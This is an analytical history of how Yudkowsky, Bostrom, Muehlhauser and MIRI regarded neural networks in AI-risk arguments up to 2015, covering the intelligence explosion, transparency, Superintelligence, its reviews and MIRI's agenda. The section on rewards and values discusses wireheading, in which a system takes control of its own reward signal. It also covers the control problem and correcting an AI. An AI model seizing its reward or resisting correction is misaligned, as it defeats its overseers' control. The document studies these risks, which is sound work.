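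Yudkowsky made a similar argument about computer chips. If human engineers double computer speed every 18 months, and the engineers are then replaced by programs running on the computers they improve, the next doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. In continuous form, if s is the engineers' subjective time and computer speed is e^s, then ds/dt = e^s. The solution is s = −log(c − t), so the speed is 1/(c − t), which becomes infinite at time c. Yudkowsky did not believe the quantitative result, since physical limits would prevent it. He believed only that progress would be much faster than with human engineers.

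Hanson objected to this way of reasoning and favoured the "outside view", which bases a prediction on similar past events and ignores the details of the new case. The past events he used were the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought faster growth. He also warned that people can easily invent abstractions about remote subjects, and should first show that the abstractions work on familiar subjects.

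Yudkowsky replied that people who use the outside view get different answers because they choose different past events. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the growth of computing power, while someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky's criticism of Hanson's confidence is fair, but it doesn't supply a value for k. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that he could make only vague qualitative predictions. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a blog post of 1 May 2013, accused him of using the thesis to win support for his plan to save the world.

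Yudkowsky noted that the arithmetic of k applies to any kind of AI, and even to genetically engineered humans or emulated brains. The value of k could differ between them, however, because he expected deliberately designed minds to be easier to improve than biological brains, which he described as "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code" that surgeons can barely read.

A neural network has some features of each. People can copy it, speed it up and edit it at will, but nobody has documented what its weights do. An AI made of neural networks might therefore understand its own weights no better than its builders do. It could still improve the program that trains its successor, as human researchers do, but every round would include a new training run, which took five to six days for AlexNet. This would make an explosion slower than one driven by direct rewriting, but it doesn't show that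 k is below 1.

Yudkowsky also compared ways to use a fixed amount of computing power for minds. He thought that adding more minds would help least, making them larger or faster would help more, and designing them better would help most. Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, but he attributed the difference in ability mostly to better algorithms. He argued that if quadrupling the brain of an *Australopithecus* were enough to make a human, evolution would have produced humans much sooner. In *New report*, a LessWrong post announcing the paper, he added that brains probably grew during human evolution because improved wiring had made extra size more useful.

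He drew further support from chess, where programmers had contributed more to progress than chip designers. Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion operations per second. He wrote that in any visibly improving computing field, modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one.

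AlexNet is a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's ranking of size below design, since its mostly old methods won once they had modern hardware and enough data. Dropout and the simpler response curve also helped, so hardware and data don't explain the whole win. Still, it suggests that the ranking was less well supported than the chess results made it seem, at least for systems that learn from data.

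Yudkowsky listed three ways in which an intelligence explosion might start. Researchers might find a breakthrough that lets an AI redesign more of its own algorithms. A "soup" of self-modifying programs, with a test that selects the best, might take off. Or someone rich might apply unprecedented computing power to "AI algorithms which don't entirely fail to scale". The last fits neural networks well, although he did not name them there and his wording was unenthusiastic. He named Google as one possible builder because its co-founder Larry Page had expressed interest in "real AI", but he understood that the company was still doing speculative work on basic algorithms.

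### The mortgage example

Neural networks have a more definite role in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014). Cambridge University Press published this chapter online on 5 July 2014, but it was much older. A September 2011 blog post, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, already describes the chapter's opening example, so the comparison below predates AlexNet by at least a year.

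In the example, a bank uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank answers that its program receives no information about race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. When ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

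In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom and Yudkowsky described a bank whose program for screening mortgage applications rejects black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, even though it isn't given their race. They wrote that if the program is a complicated neural network or the product of simulated evolution, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it does this. A decision tree or a Bayesian network is much easier to inspect, so an auditor might discover that the program uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas.

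A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount and, if so, whether the applicant has ever lived in one of the districts on a list. An auditor can follow a rejected application through the questions and find the one that caused the rejection.

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Suppose a bank's program approves only applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and one table gives high earners a 95% chance if they have never lived in a listed district and 80% if they have. If 60% of black high earners and 10% of white high earners have lived in those districts, the program approves 40% of the black high earners and 90% of the white high earners. Race is not among the program's inputs,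 but an auditor can see the cause of the difference in the table.

A neural network could make the same decisions. But the address might affect hundreds of hidden units, each of which also responds to income, age and everything else on the form, so no single weight would correspond to the rule about districts.

Even so, "nearly impossible" is too strong for this case. The auditor could resubmit a rejected application with only the address changed and see whether the decision changed too. The auditor could also use the chain rule, as training does, to calculate how a small change in each input would affect the output. These tests would probably expose the use of addresses, but they would not prove that the network never discriminates through some other combination of inputs that the auditor hasn't tried. The simpler methods are therefore still better when somebody needs a guarantee.

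Later in the chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky considered which current methods might lead to an AI whose goals stay predictable as it modifies itself. They suggested that Bayesian AI was more promising than evolutionary programming and genetic algorithms, but acknowledged that this was controversial. Their comparison did not include neural networks, although Yudkowsky had criticised these alongside evolutionary programming in his 2008 chapter on global risk.

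### Transparency and capability

Muehlhauser quoted the mortgage passage in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a MIRI post of 25 August 2013. He presented a common view, partly to invite criticism of it. On this view, black-box testing, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, gives some confidence in a system. People can check the system more thoroughly if they can also inspect how it works, but many of AI's most useful methods are among the hardest to inspect.

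He supported this with quotations from specialists in safety engineering. One wrote that neural networks predict well but are hard to interpret, while decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret but usually predict less well. Another wrote that developers can learn little about why a network produced a certain result by inspecting its weights. A third wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of GOFAI were "as nothing" compared with those of neural networks and genetic algorithms.

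Muehlhauser gave deep learning two sentences, calling it "another popular machine learning technique" that also tends to be non-transparent and noting that it was inspired by the visual system. Listing it beside neural networks was odd, since deep learning mostly consists of training them. Most of his quotations about neural networks date from before 2010, and he did not mention the ImageNet result from ten months earlier. That result would have strengthened his argument, because developers can fairly easily give up a little accuracy for transparency, but the opaque method was now far ahead on ImageNet.

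Muehlhauser summarised the common view that logic-based AI is usually more transparent than statistical methods, because people write out the system's knowledge as statements with precise meanings. Some of these systems allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Engineers had at least partly verified compilers, flight control systems and the cores of operating systems this way. He also noted that a proof is only as good as the designers' ability to foresee the conditions of use, and that even in one much-cited project only about a tenth of the system had gone through formal methods.

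Muehlhauser wrote that the common view suggests investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque methods more transparent. He gave two examples of the latter for neural networks. Researchers had tried to extract readable rules from trained networks, with results he called "still fairly primitive". They could also search for the input that most strongly activates a particular unit, which gives an idea of what the unit has learned to detect. This work later grew into the field of interpretability.

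He was unsure about the comparison. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept might be no clearer than a large neural network, and 100,000 logical rules might be harder to understand than a Bayesian network of 100,000 nodes. Small models are easy to read partly because of their size. If the bank's tree had 50,000 questions, an auditor could still trace one rejection but would struggle to see the overall pattern.

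Muehlhauser thought that people could at least ask a big Bayesian network what it "believes about X". A commenter in *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, the LessWrong thread about the post, objected that this works only if some node corresponds exactly to X and the user knows which. Someone replied that a Bayesian network can handle many queries involving more than one node, such as the probability of A given B. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because A and B must still be expressible in terms of the network's nodes.

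Another commenter rejected transparency as a goal, arguing that programmers who read source code trust its comments and variable names and then test less carefully. The commenter preferred to have two separate teams write the system and attack each other's version without seeing the code. The reply used quicksort, a common sorting method, as an example. Tests on a thousand large random lists will probably show that it is fast, but an attacker who studies the code can construct a list that makes it extremely slow. For 1,000 items, a simple version needs roughly 10,000 comparisons on a typical list and about 500,000 on the worst. The commenter answered that serious testers would try bad cases as well as random ones, but conceded that nobody knew how to test a novel and complex system properly. This problem would apply to AGI, which would be both novel and complex.

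The thread also contains an objection to making neural networks transparent at all. One commenter asked why anyone would run a network if a tool could turn it into an accessible formal model of its behaviour. An answer is that the model could be useful for checking the network even if it were slower or covered only part of the network's behaviour.

Someone else asked how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a "Friendly" AI, but nobody replied. The preference for transparent methods depended on the answer, because if developers could reach AGI only with opaque methods, they would have to make those methods safe or do without AGI.

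## Bostrom's Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) took up the same questions at book length and reached far more readers than MIRI's papers had. Most of the book is about what a machine much more intelligent than people might do and how its builders could control it. He wrote in the preface that his argument did not assume a big breakthrough in AI was near. He discussed neural networks mainly in the first two chapters, which cover the history of AI and the possible routes to superintelligence, and returned to brain-inspired AI in chapter 14, on strategy.

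Oxford University Press published the first edition of *Superintelligence* in July 2014, but Bostrom had done most of the research well before then. He last retrieved the web sources in his bibliography in late October 2013. AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest a year earlier, so he could easily have cited it, but the DQN preprint didn't appear until about two months later, probably too late to include.

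### One classifier among many

On pages 7 to 9, Bostrom describes neural networks as part of a revival of interest in AI, which had collapsed in the late 1980s after expert systems disappointed the people who paid for them. These programs drew conclusions from facts and rules that programmers had typed in. Small ones were of little use, large ones cost too much to keep up to date, and one slightly wrong assumption could make them produce nonsense. Neural networks, which became popular in the 1990s along with genetic algorithms, were less brittle. Damage to part of a network usually made its answers a little worse instead of useless, and a network could learn categories from examples without anyone defining them first.

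Bostrom's example is a network that learned to distinguish the sonar signals of submarines, mines and sea life better than human experts could. He gives no source. In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 1988, Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to distinguish metal cylinders from rocks. ImageNet, with its thousand categories, would have been a much harder and more recent example.

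Bostrom is better on the early history. In an endnote, he traces the mathematics of backpropagation to Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho's 1969 work on optimising multi-stage processes. Minsky and Papert published their criticism of networks without hidden layers in the same year. Yudkowsky had dated the discovery to 1974 and treated the delay as a sign of how long easy mathematics can take to find. On Bostrom's account, the basic algorithm was already in print in 1969, but many neural network researchers did not notice it until 1986.

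Bostrom plays down the revival after describing it. He writes that he does not mean "to sing the praises" of neural networks or genetic algorithms. He says a major advance of the previous twenty years was the discovery that methods that look very different are special cases of the same mathematics. For instance, many neural networks are classifiers that perform maximum likelihood estimation, which puts them in the same family as decision trees, naive Bayes and several other methods.

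Training by maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make the correct answers in the training examples as probable as possible. Suppose one set of weights gives the correct labels of three photographs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, whose product is 0.36. Another set gives each correct label 0.6, for a product of 0.216, so the first set is better. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, the best network of 2012, this way, so the description fits it as well as the older networks.

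Bostrom describes a perfect Bayesian agent as the ideal behind all these methods. The agent first gives every possible world a probability, with higher probabilities for simpler worlds, and then eliminates the worlds its observations rule out. He pictures the probability as sand on a sheet of paper. An observation clears the sand from some areas, and the agent spreads that sand over the rest. If four worlds start at 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 and an observation rules out the first, the other three rise to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

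Bostrom describes an ideal agent that chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, Σ U(w) · P(w|a), where U(w) is how good world w is and P(w|a) is its probability if the agent takes that action. No computer could do this for every possible world, since even a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Bostrom therefore regards AI as a search for shortcuts that come close enough to the ideal to be useful.

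The view that all these methods approximate one ideal is respectable, and it explains why Bostrom had little interest in which was ahead in 2013. Choosing between them is then a matter of trade-offs, and he lists several, including memory, computing time and how easily a person can follow the workings. But knowing the ideal does not help predict which approximation will improve most with more data and faster hardware. Yudkowsky's argument that successful networks must have Bayesian structure had the same gap. Bostrom mentions in a parenthesis on page 11 that machine learning had "benefitted enormously" from faster computers and larger datasets, but he does not ask how much more it could gain from them.

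Bostrom's least flattering remark about neural networks, in an endnote on page 262, is that for many applications what they learn differs little from linear regression, a technique that Legendre and Gauss developed in the early 1800s. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best fits the data. A single unit with no response curve also computes a weighted sum, and training it for long enough in small steps gives it nearly the same weights.

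The comparison fails for exclusive or, where the output should be 1 only if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Linear regression fits a formula of the form c + ax + by, and the best fit here is a = 0, b = 0 and c = 0.5, which gives 0.5 in all four cases. A network with two hidden units can get all four right. The first unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, the second outputs 1 only if both are, and the network's output is the first minus the second.

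Bostrom knew this, since he writes on page 8 that hidden layers let a network learn a much wider range of functions. The endnote may be fair to many of the small networks in commercial use at the time, but it would mislead a reader about AlexNet, which had seven hidden layers.

### The state of the art in 2013

Later in the first chapter, Bostrom reviews what AI could already do. Neural networks had recently changed two of the fields he covers, but he does not mention them in his discussion of either.

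| Subject | Bostrom's account | What neural networks had done by October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition (p. 14) | Has "proved challenging", with a fair amount of progress | AlexNet had an error of 15.3% on ImageNet, against 26.2% for the runner-up |
| Speech recognition (p. 15) | Uses statistical techniques such as hidden Markov models; accurate enough for practical use | Microsoft's deep network got 18.5% of words wrong, against 27.4% for the older method |
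| Backgammon (p. 12) | TD-Gammon reached championship level by reinforcement learning and playing itself | TD-Gammon was itself a neural network |
| Go (p. 13) | Programs play like very strong amateurs | Nothing comparable |

His statements are accurate but incomplete. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a hidden sequence of sounds. Each sound has a certain probability of following the one before and of producing the recorded audio, and the program searches for the most probable sequence. Microsoft's deep network worked inside such a model, replacing the part that estimates which sound best matches each moment of audio. Speech recognition still used hidden Markov models in 2013, but page 15 does not mention that the new network had cut errors by about a third.

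Bostrom's backgammon entry names TD-Gammon's learning technique, temporal difference learning, but leaves out the neural network that stored its estimates. TD-Gammon learned by moving its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next position, and DQN later did essentially the same with Atari screens. The omission is small, but someone who knew about both the technique and the network could more easily have seen why DeepMind's approach might work.

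In the entry on Go, Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the human world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate of about one dan a year. The Zen programs had reached 6 dan by 2012, using random simulated games and some machine learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Bostrom's extrapolation was reasonable for the methods it covered, but it failed because DeepMind added deep neural networks to them.

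Bostrom reported four polls that defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The combined median answers gave a 10% chance of it by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He thought these numbers gave too little probability to later dates, or to its not arriving even by 2100.

The pollsters collected the answers between November 2012 and May 2013, just after the ImageNet contest, and the results roughly suggest that experts did not see it as a turning point. Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, 29 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2050. The 2011 conference poll that Muehlhauser had reported gave the same year. The two polls asked different people, so the comparison is weak, but Bostrom was at least not ignoring a consensus that AGI had suddenly come closer.

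Bostrom's bibliography lists the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams but nothing by Krizhevsky, LeCun, Bengio or Mnih, and the index has no entry for deep learning. He does cite a neural model that *Science* published in November 2012, between the ImageNet results and the presentation of AlexNet. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo had simulated about 2.5 million brain cells, which together could recognise handwritten digits and do simple memory tasks. Bostrom mentions the model in an endnote on brain emulation, the subject of a long technical report he co-wrote in 2008.

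Bostrom had contact with the field, so isolation from it cannot explain the gap. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, for extensive discussions. He also thanks Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group had won several image-recognition contests with neural networks in 2011 and 2012. He probably did not think recent results in one branch of machine learning mattered much to a book about the distant future.

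### Flight or fire

In chapter 2, Bostrom considers several routes to superintelligence, including AI, whole brain emulation and the genetic enhancement of people. He mentions neural networks only under AI, as an example of a method inspired by the brain.

Bostrom gave evolutionary search much more attention. He put the number of nerve cells in all the world's animals at about 10^25 and calculated that simulating a billion years of their evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The fastest supercomputer of September 2013, China's Tianhe-2, performed 3.39 × 10^16. Ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, and at that pace closing the gap would take about 97 to 184 years. A well-designed search could avoid much of the waste in natural evolution, but Bostrom couldn't say whether this would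 reduce the computation by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five, so he concluded that the estimate was little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution but not to train a neural network, although his figures allow a crude estimate. By his numbers, a human brain has just under 10^11 nerve cells, and a very simple model of a nerve cell needs about 1,000 operations per second. A network of that size would therefore need about 10^14 operations per second to run at the speed of a brain. The supercomputer Tianhe-2 could have run it 339 times faster, giving it twenty years of experience in about three weeks. More realistic models of a nerve cell need at least a thousand times as much computation, and the estimate doesn't show that such a network would have learned anything useful. But it does suggest that hardware was a far smaller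 obstacle to training one large network than to repeating evolution.

Bostrom treats imitation of the brain as a matter of degree, ranging from whole brain emulation to methods that borrow only general principles. His examples of such principles are neural networks, the layered organisation of perception, and reinforcement learning. DeepMind combined all three in DQN, though Bostrom did not propose that combination. He wrote that a hybrid of brain-inspired and purely artificial methods might "cross the finishing line" before anyone had worked out how the brain operates, and that the result need not look much like a brain.

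Bostrom left open how closely machine intelligence would have to imitate the brain. Birds showed that flight was possible, but the first aeroplanes did not flap their wings. People first mastered fire, however, by copying fires that occurred naturally. He wrote that "the jury is out" on whether machine intelligence will be more like flight or fire. Yudkowsky had used the Wright brothers to argue that likeness to a bird or a brain is no reason to expect success. Bostrom's position is more even-handed because he also considers fire, which people copied long before they understood it.

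A supporter of deep learning could also have agreed with other passages in the first two chapters. Bostrom thought it clear that learning must be part of an AGI's core design, not an addition, and he thought the design would probably need a way to extract useful concepts from sensory data. He noted that playing chess well had turned out to need only a fairly simple algorithm, and he was tempted to speculate that general reasoning might too.

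Bostrom thought that AI was held back by a lack of theoretical insight, while whole brain emulation depended mainly on equipment such as microscopes and computers, whose progress anyone can observe. People would therefore probably have some warning before emulation arrived, and he was confident that it was at least fifteen years away. With AI, somebody might have the crucial idea at any time. He thought it likely that a person could in principle write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer of the day, but unlikely that anyone would soon work out how.

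Neural networks fit neither Bostrom's description of emulation nor his description of AI, because they improve with better equipment, as Krizhevsky and colleagues had pointed out, but do not require anybody to scan a brain. If AGI came from neural networks, the warning signs would include falling error rates and growing budgets for computing, and sudden insight would matter less. Overlooking this is the most serious problem with treating neural networks as one classifier among many, since Bostrom considers throughout the book how much warning people will get.

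### Neuromorphic AI and its safety

Bostrom returns to brain-inspired AI in chapter 14, where he asks whether people who worry about AI should encourage research on whole brain emulation. Emulation looks like the safer way to reach machine intelligence, because an emulation of a decent person might have decent motives and people already know something about what human minds can and cannot do.

One of Bostrom's objections is what he calls a technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to produce another. Research on emulation would yield a lot of data about the brain and better models of parts of it. Somebody might use these to build neuromorphic AI long before anyone could emulate a whole brain. Bostrom defines neuromorphic AI as AI that mimics some aspects of how the cortex is organised, but not accurately enough to count as an emulation. As historical support, he lists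 techniques that AI has taken from the study of brains and other living things, starting with artificial neurons and neural networks.

Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI probably less safe than either synthetic AI or whole brain emulation. Engineers usually need a reasonably good understanding of how a system will work to build it from nothing, but they may be able to copy parts of a brain without one. The same is true of emulation, but a sufficiently accurate emulation would inherit human motives, which neuromorphic AI would not have by default. Bostrom expected this ranking to hold only on average, with some synthetic designs being less safe than some neuromorphic ones.

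Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with emulation, 40% with synthetic AI and 60% with neuromorphic AI. If a push for emulation succeeds half the time and otherwise produces neuromorphic AI, the average risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%, no better than not pushing for emulation and getting synthetic AI. After emulation, the world would still face a second transition, because someone would eventually develop the more powerful synthetic AI. If that transition carries a 25% risk even with the help of emulated researchers, the total risk for emulation rises to 20% + 80% × 25% = 40%, and the risk of the whole strategy rises to 50%.

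Bostrom concluded that promoting emulation makes the most sense for someone who is very pessimistic about people controlling AI and not too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition. They would also have to expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time otherwise, and want superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

It is unclear whether networks like AlexNet count as neuromorphic AI in this argument. They literally fit the definition, since convolutional layers mimic an aspect of the visual cortex. But Bostrom seems to have had in mind AI derived from brain scanning, with engineers "cobbling together pieces plagiarized from biology". AlexNet's builders knew exactly what they had put into it, but they could not say what most of its 60 million parameters did after training, because training had set them.

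Bostrom's reason for the danger still applies to such a network. He contrasts copying a system, which takes little understanding, with designing one, which takes a lot. Training is another way to get a working system without understanding it. Bostrom knew that some networks are opaque, since he and Yudkowsky had written about the bank whose mortgage program nobody could explain, but in chapter 14 he does not connect that problem with the ranking.

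Bostrom comes closer to describing deep learning when he discusses computer hardware on page 240. He argues that faster computers would let people substitute computing power for skill. They might encourage "brute-force techniques", meaning genetic algorithms and other methods that generate many candidates and discard the bad ones. These methods take less understanding to use, and they may produce untidy systems that are harder to control. Backpropagation doesn't generate and discard candidates, but the rest of the description fits deep learning well. Bostrom tentatively concludes that faster progress in hardware is undesirable, at least for someone whose main concern is humanity's long-term survival.

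Bostrom discusses computer hardware for several pages but says almost nothing about data, which could also offer a way to influence AI. AlexNet had depended on its labelled photographs as much as on its graphics cards. If AGI depends on large collections of data, the organisations that own them have an advantage, and rules about the use of data might be used to slow or steer AGI's development.

### Rewards and values

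The book's main technical problem is value loading, and learning is a large part of it. In chapter 12, Bostrom argues that nobody could write out human values in code. The word "happiness" would need a definition, and so would every word in the definition, down to terms a computer can process. He compares values with vision, which seems simple because people do it without effort but requires an enormous amount of work from the brain. The comparison was better than he may have realised, because AlexNet had just shown that a program could learn from examples to recognise objects that nobody had managed to define.

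He then considers ways for an AI to learn values, and rejects reinforcement learning, the method behind DQN (pp. 188–189). A program that learns backgammon this way gets better at estimating how useful each position is, but its final goal of maximizing reward never changes. Because reward is just a signal the system receives, a system that understood its situation well enough might take control of the signal instead of doing what its builders wanted. Bostrom calls this wireheading.

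DQN's discount factor can be used to show how much a program could gain by controlling its own reward. With a discount of 0.99 per step, playing the game as intended for an average of 0.1 points a step is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A program that could set its own reward to 1 at every step would get 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. DQN could not do this because it could only move a simulated joystick. The argument is strong for the systems it concerns, which can model and influence the machinery that rewards them. Better neural networks would not remove the problem, and might make it worse by giving the system a better model of the world.

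Bostrom is more hopeful about value learning (pp. 192–198), in which the AI tries to find out what the right values are. He imagines an AI whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The AI doesn't know what the description is, but it can gather evidence about it. Its goal stays the same while its beliefs about what the goal requires improve.

The formal version builds on work by Daniel Dewey, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford. The AI picks the action a that maximises Σ_w P(w|a) Σ_U U(w) · P(V(U)|w), given its evidence so far. Here w is a possible world, U is a possible set of values in the form of a utility function, and P(V(U)|w) is the probability that U is the correct one in that world. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance that the envelope describes values A and a 40% chance that it describes values B. One plan scores 10 under A and 0 under B, for an expected 6. Another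 scores 6 under A and 8 under B, for an expected 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8. The AI chooses the second, because its uncertainty makes it avoid plans that would be terrible if it had guessed wrong.

The hard part is defining V, the criterion that determines which values are correct. In the example, the correct values are whatever is written in the envelope, but no one has written a full account of human values. Bostrom thought the approach was promising but needed much more research. The formula does not specify what kind of program would do the learning. A neural network could in principle supply the probabilities, but it would then be difficult to check whether the network had learned the intended criterion or something that merely matched it in training.

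### The paperback, the reviews and the reading group

In the 2016 paperback, Bostrom left the first chapter's passages on neural networks, speech and object recognition unchanged, so new readers got an account of machine learning from 2013. He also still wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. The printer's file is dated 2 February 2016, six days after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion. Publishers often reprint books with few changes, so the unchanged text is weak evidence of what Bostrom believed by then.

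Early reviewers paid little attention to that account. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* and called it "markedly more up-to-date" than earlier conference papers, edited volumes and journalism about long-term AI risk. Comparison with those sources makes the praise easier to earn. Brundage completed the final version of the review in July 2015, five months after the DQN paper appeared in *Nature*, and did not say the book had missed deep learning.

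Brundage's review quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, who doubted that more computing power and knowledge would lead to enormously greater intelligence. He suggested that AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. Brundage concluded from this, and from Hanson's doubts that one project could outpace the rest of the world, that Bostrom had not settled the question of an intelligence explosion. Bengio's objection is about how far intelligence can go, whatever method is used, but the wall was a hypothesis, and he had no more direct evidence for it than Bostrom had for an explosion.

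Goertzel (2015), in a review essay also called *Superintelligence*, came closer to discussing machine learning. Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky look at intelligence "through the lens of reinforcement learning". In his account, they imagine a system that maximises a reward, show that this could be disastrous if the reward is for something foolish, and then present the danger as a problem with AI in general. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory, in which intelligence develops in an open-ended way together with its environment and has no fixed reward to maximise.

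The criticism is partly right. Bostrom rejected reward as a way to load values, but he did so because he expected a reward maximiser to behave badly, and many of his other arguments also assume a system with a definite final goal. AlexNet is not such a system, because although its training minimised an error, afterwards it only labelled pictures. DQN, however, chose actions for the points they would bring. Whether the book's warnings apply to neural networks therefore depends more on what people train them to do than on the networks themselves. Goertzel's alternative is much vaguer than the view it was meant to replace, and it gives no reason to think that companies would avoid building profitable reward maximisers.

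LessWrong readers worked through the book week by week from September 2014. In the first instalment of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, Grace (2014) summarised the history of AI a little more favourably to neural networks than Bostrom had. She wrote that people widely considered newer methods, such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, more promising than GOFAI. She also repeated his point that identifying objects had turned out to be hard for AI, although the lowest error rate on ImageNet had by then fallen to 6.7%.

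She also explained maximum likelihood, using an example to contrast it with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose you get a message saying you have won a car. You would be most likely to get that message if you really had won, so maximum likelihood favours that explanation. A Bayesian also considers how common each explanation is. If a real winner always gets the message, 1% of spam emails contain it, and spam emails are a million times more common than wins, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the message is spam. A network trained purely by maximum likelihood is trained without regard to how plausible each setting of its weights was beforehand, so it is further from Bostrom's ideal agent than his first chapter suggests.

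Two exchanges in the comments were closer to the issues that deep learning later raised. One reader asked whether it was dangerous for a company like Google to use its growing store of human knowledge as a dataset for developing AGI. Another thought Google was still quite far from AGI, but that governments should seriously regulate such efforts. The first reader's question was about the role of data, which the book had mostly left out.

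The other exchange concerned the fable at the start of the book, in which sparrows go looking for an owl to help them before anyone has worked out how to tame one. A reader in Grace's thread objected that the sensible way to learn to control owls is to experiment on young ones, and that research without any owls probably wouldn't be much use. Someone replied that physicists study quantum computing without quantum computers, and that Turing had learned a lot about computers before any existed. Bostrom sided with the sparrows who stayed behind, and argued in chapter 14 that trial and error could play only a small part in solving the control problem. His argument is more plausible if AGI will be a new kind of program. If it was going to be a larger descendant of AlexNet and DQN, researchers in 2014 could already experiment on early versions of it.

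## MIRI's research agenda of 2014 and 2015

MIRI shared Bostrom's view that trial and error would not solve the control problem, and in December 2014 it published a plan for working on the problem mathematically. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called an AI "aligned" if it is smarter than people and reliably pursues beneficial goals. They asked how to build an agent that sticks to the goals its programmers give it, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent lets programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

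They argued that tests alone could not justify trusting such a system. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified a signal from nearby computers. A simulation of the board would have revealed this only if the programmers had thought to include radio waves.

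Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal understanding of exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why that particular system should solve it. They thought work on the second question had to wait for practical designs of smarter-than-human AI, so they began with the first.

MIRI's researchers took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play perfectly. It would lay out every possible continuation as a branching tree, mark the finished games as won, lost or drawn, and work backwards to find the best first move. No computer can do this for the whole game, but practical programs search part of the same tree.

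### The six problems

The agenda covers six topics, each with its own supporting paper. The first is realistic world-models, or how an AI can learn about a world that contains it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives a stream of bits, considers every computer program that could have produced them and gives more weight to shorter programs. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds actions and rewards. Both assume that the learner is outside the world it studies, whereas a real AI runs on hardware that its own actions can change. The topic also includes how an AI can keep track of its goals when its theory of the world changes. If programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the AI adopts a theory of physics in which atoms are not basic, it needs a way to identify diamonds under the new theory.

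Decision theory is the study of what it means for an AI to choose the best action. Suppose two identical programs play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other program does, so programs that use standard causal reasoning both defect and get 1 point each. But identical programs always make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein also asked what happens if the other program makes the same choice only 98% of the time. If the first program may count on that match, cooperating has an expected score of 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 points and defecting 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. They wanted a theory that explains when a program may count on such a match.

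Logical uncertainty concerns facts that a reasoner could work out in principle but hasn't. For example, someone may have the complete plans of a very complicated machine and still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what they know.

MIRI called self-trust Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. An AI that designs a smarter successor cannot predict everything the successor will do, because a successor it could fully predict would not be smarter. It could instead try to prove that the successor reasons soundly. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies on proofs in such a system cannot show that a successor using the same system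 reasons soundly.

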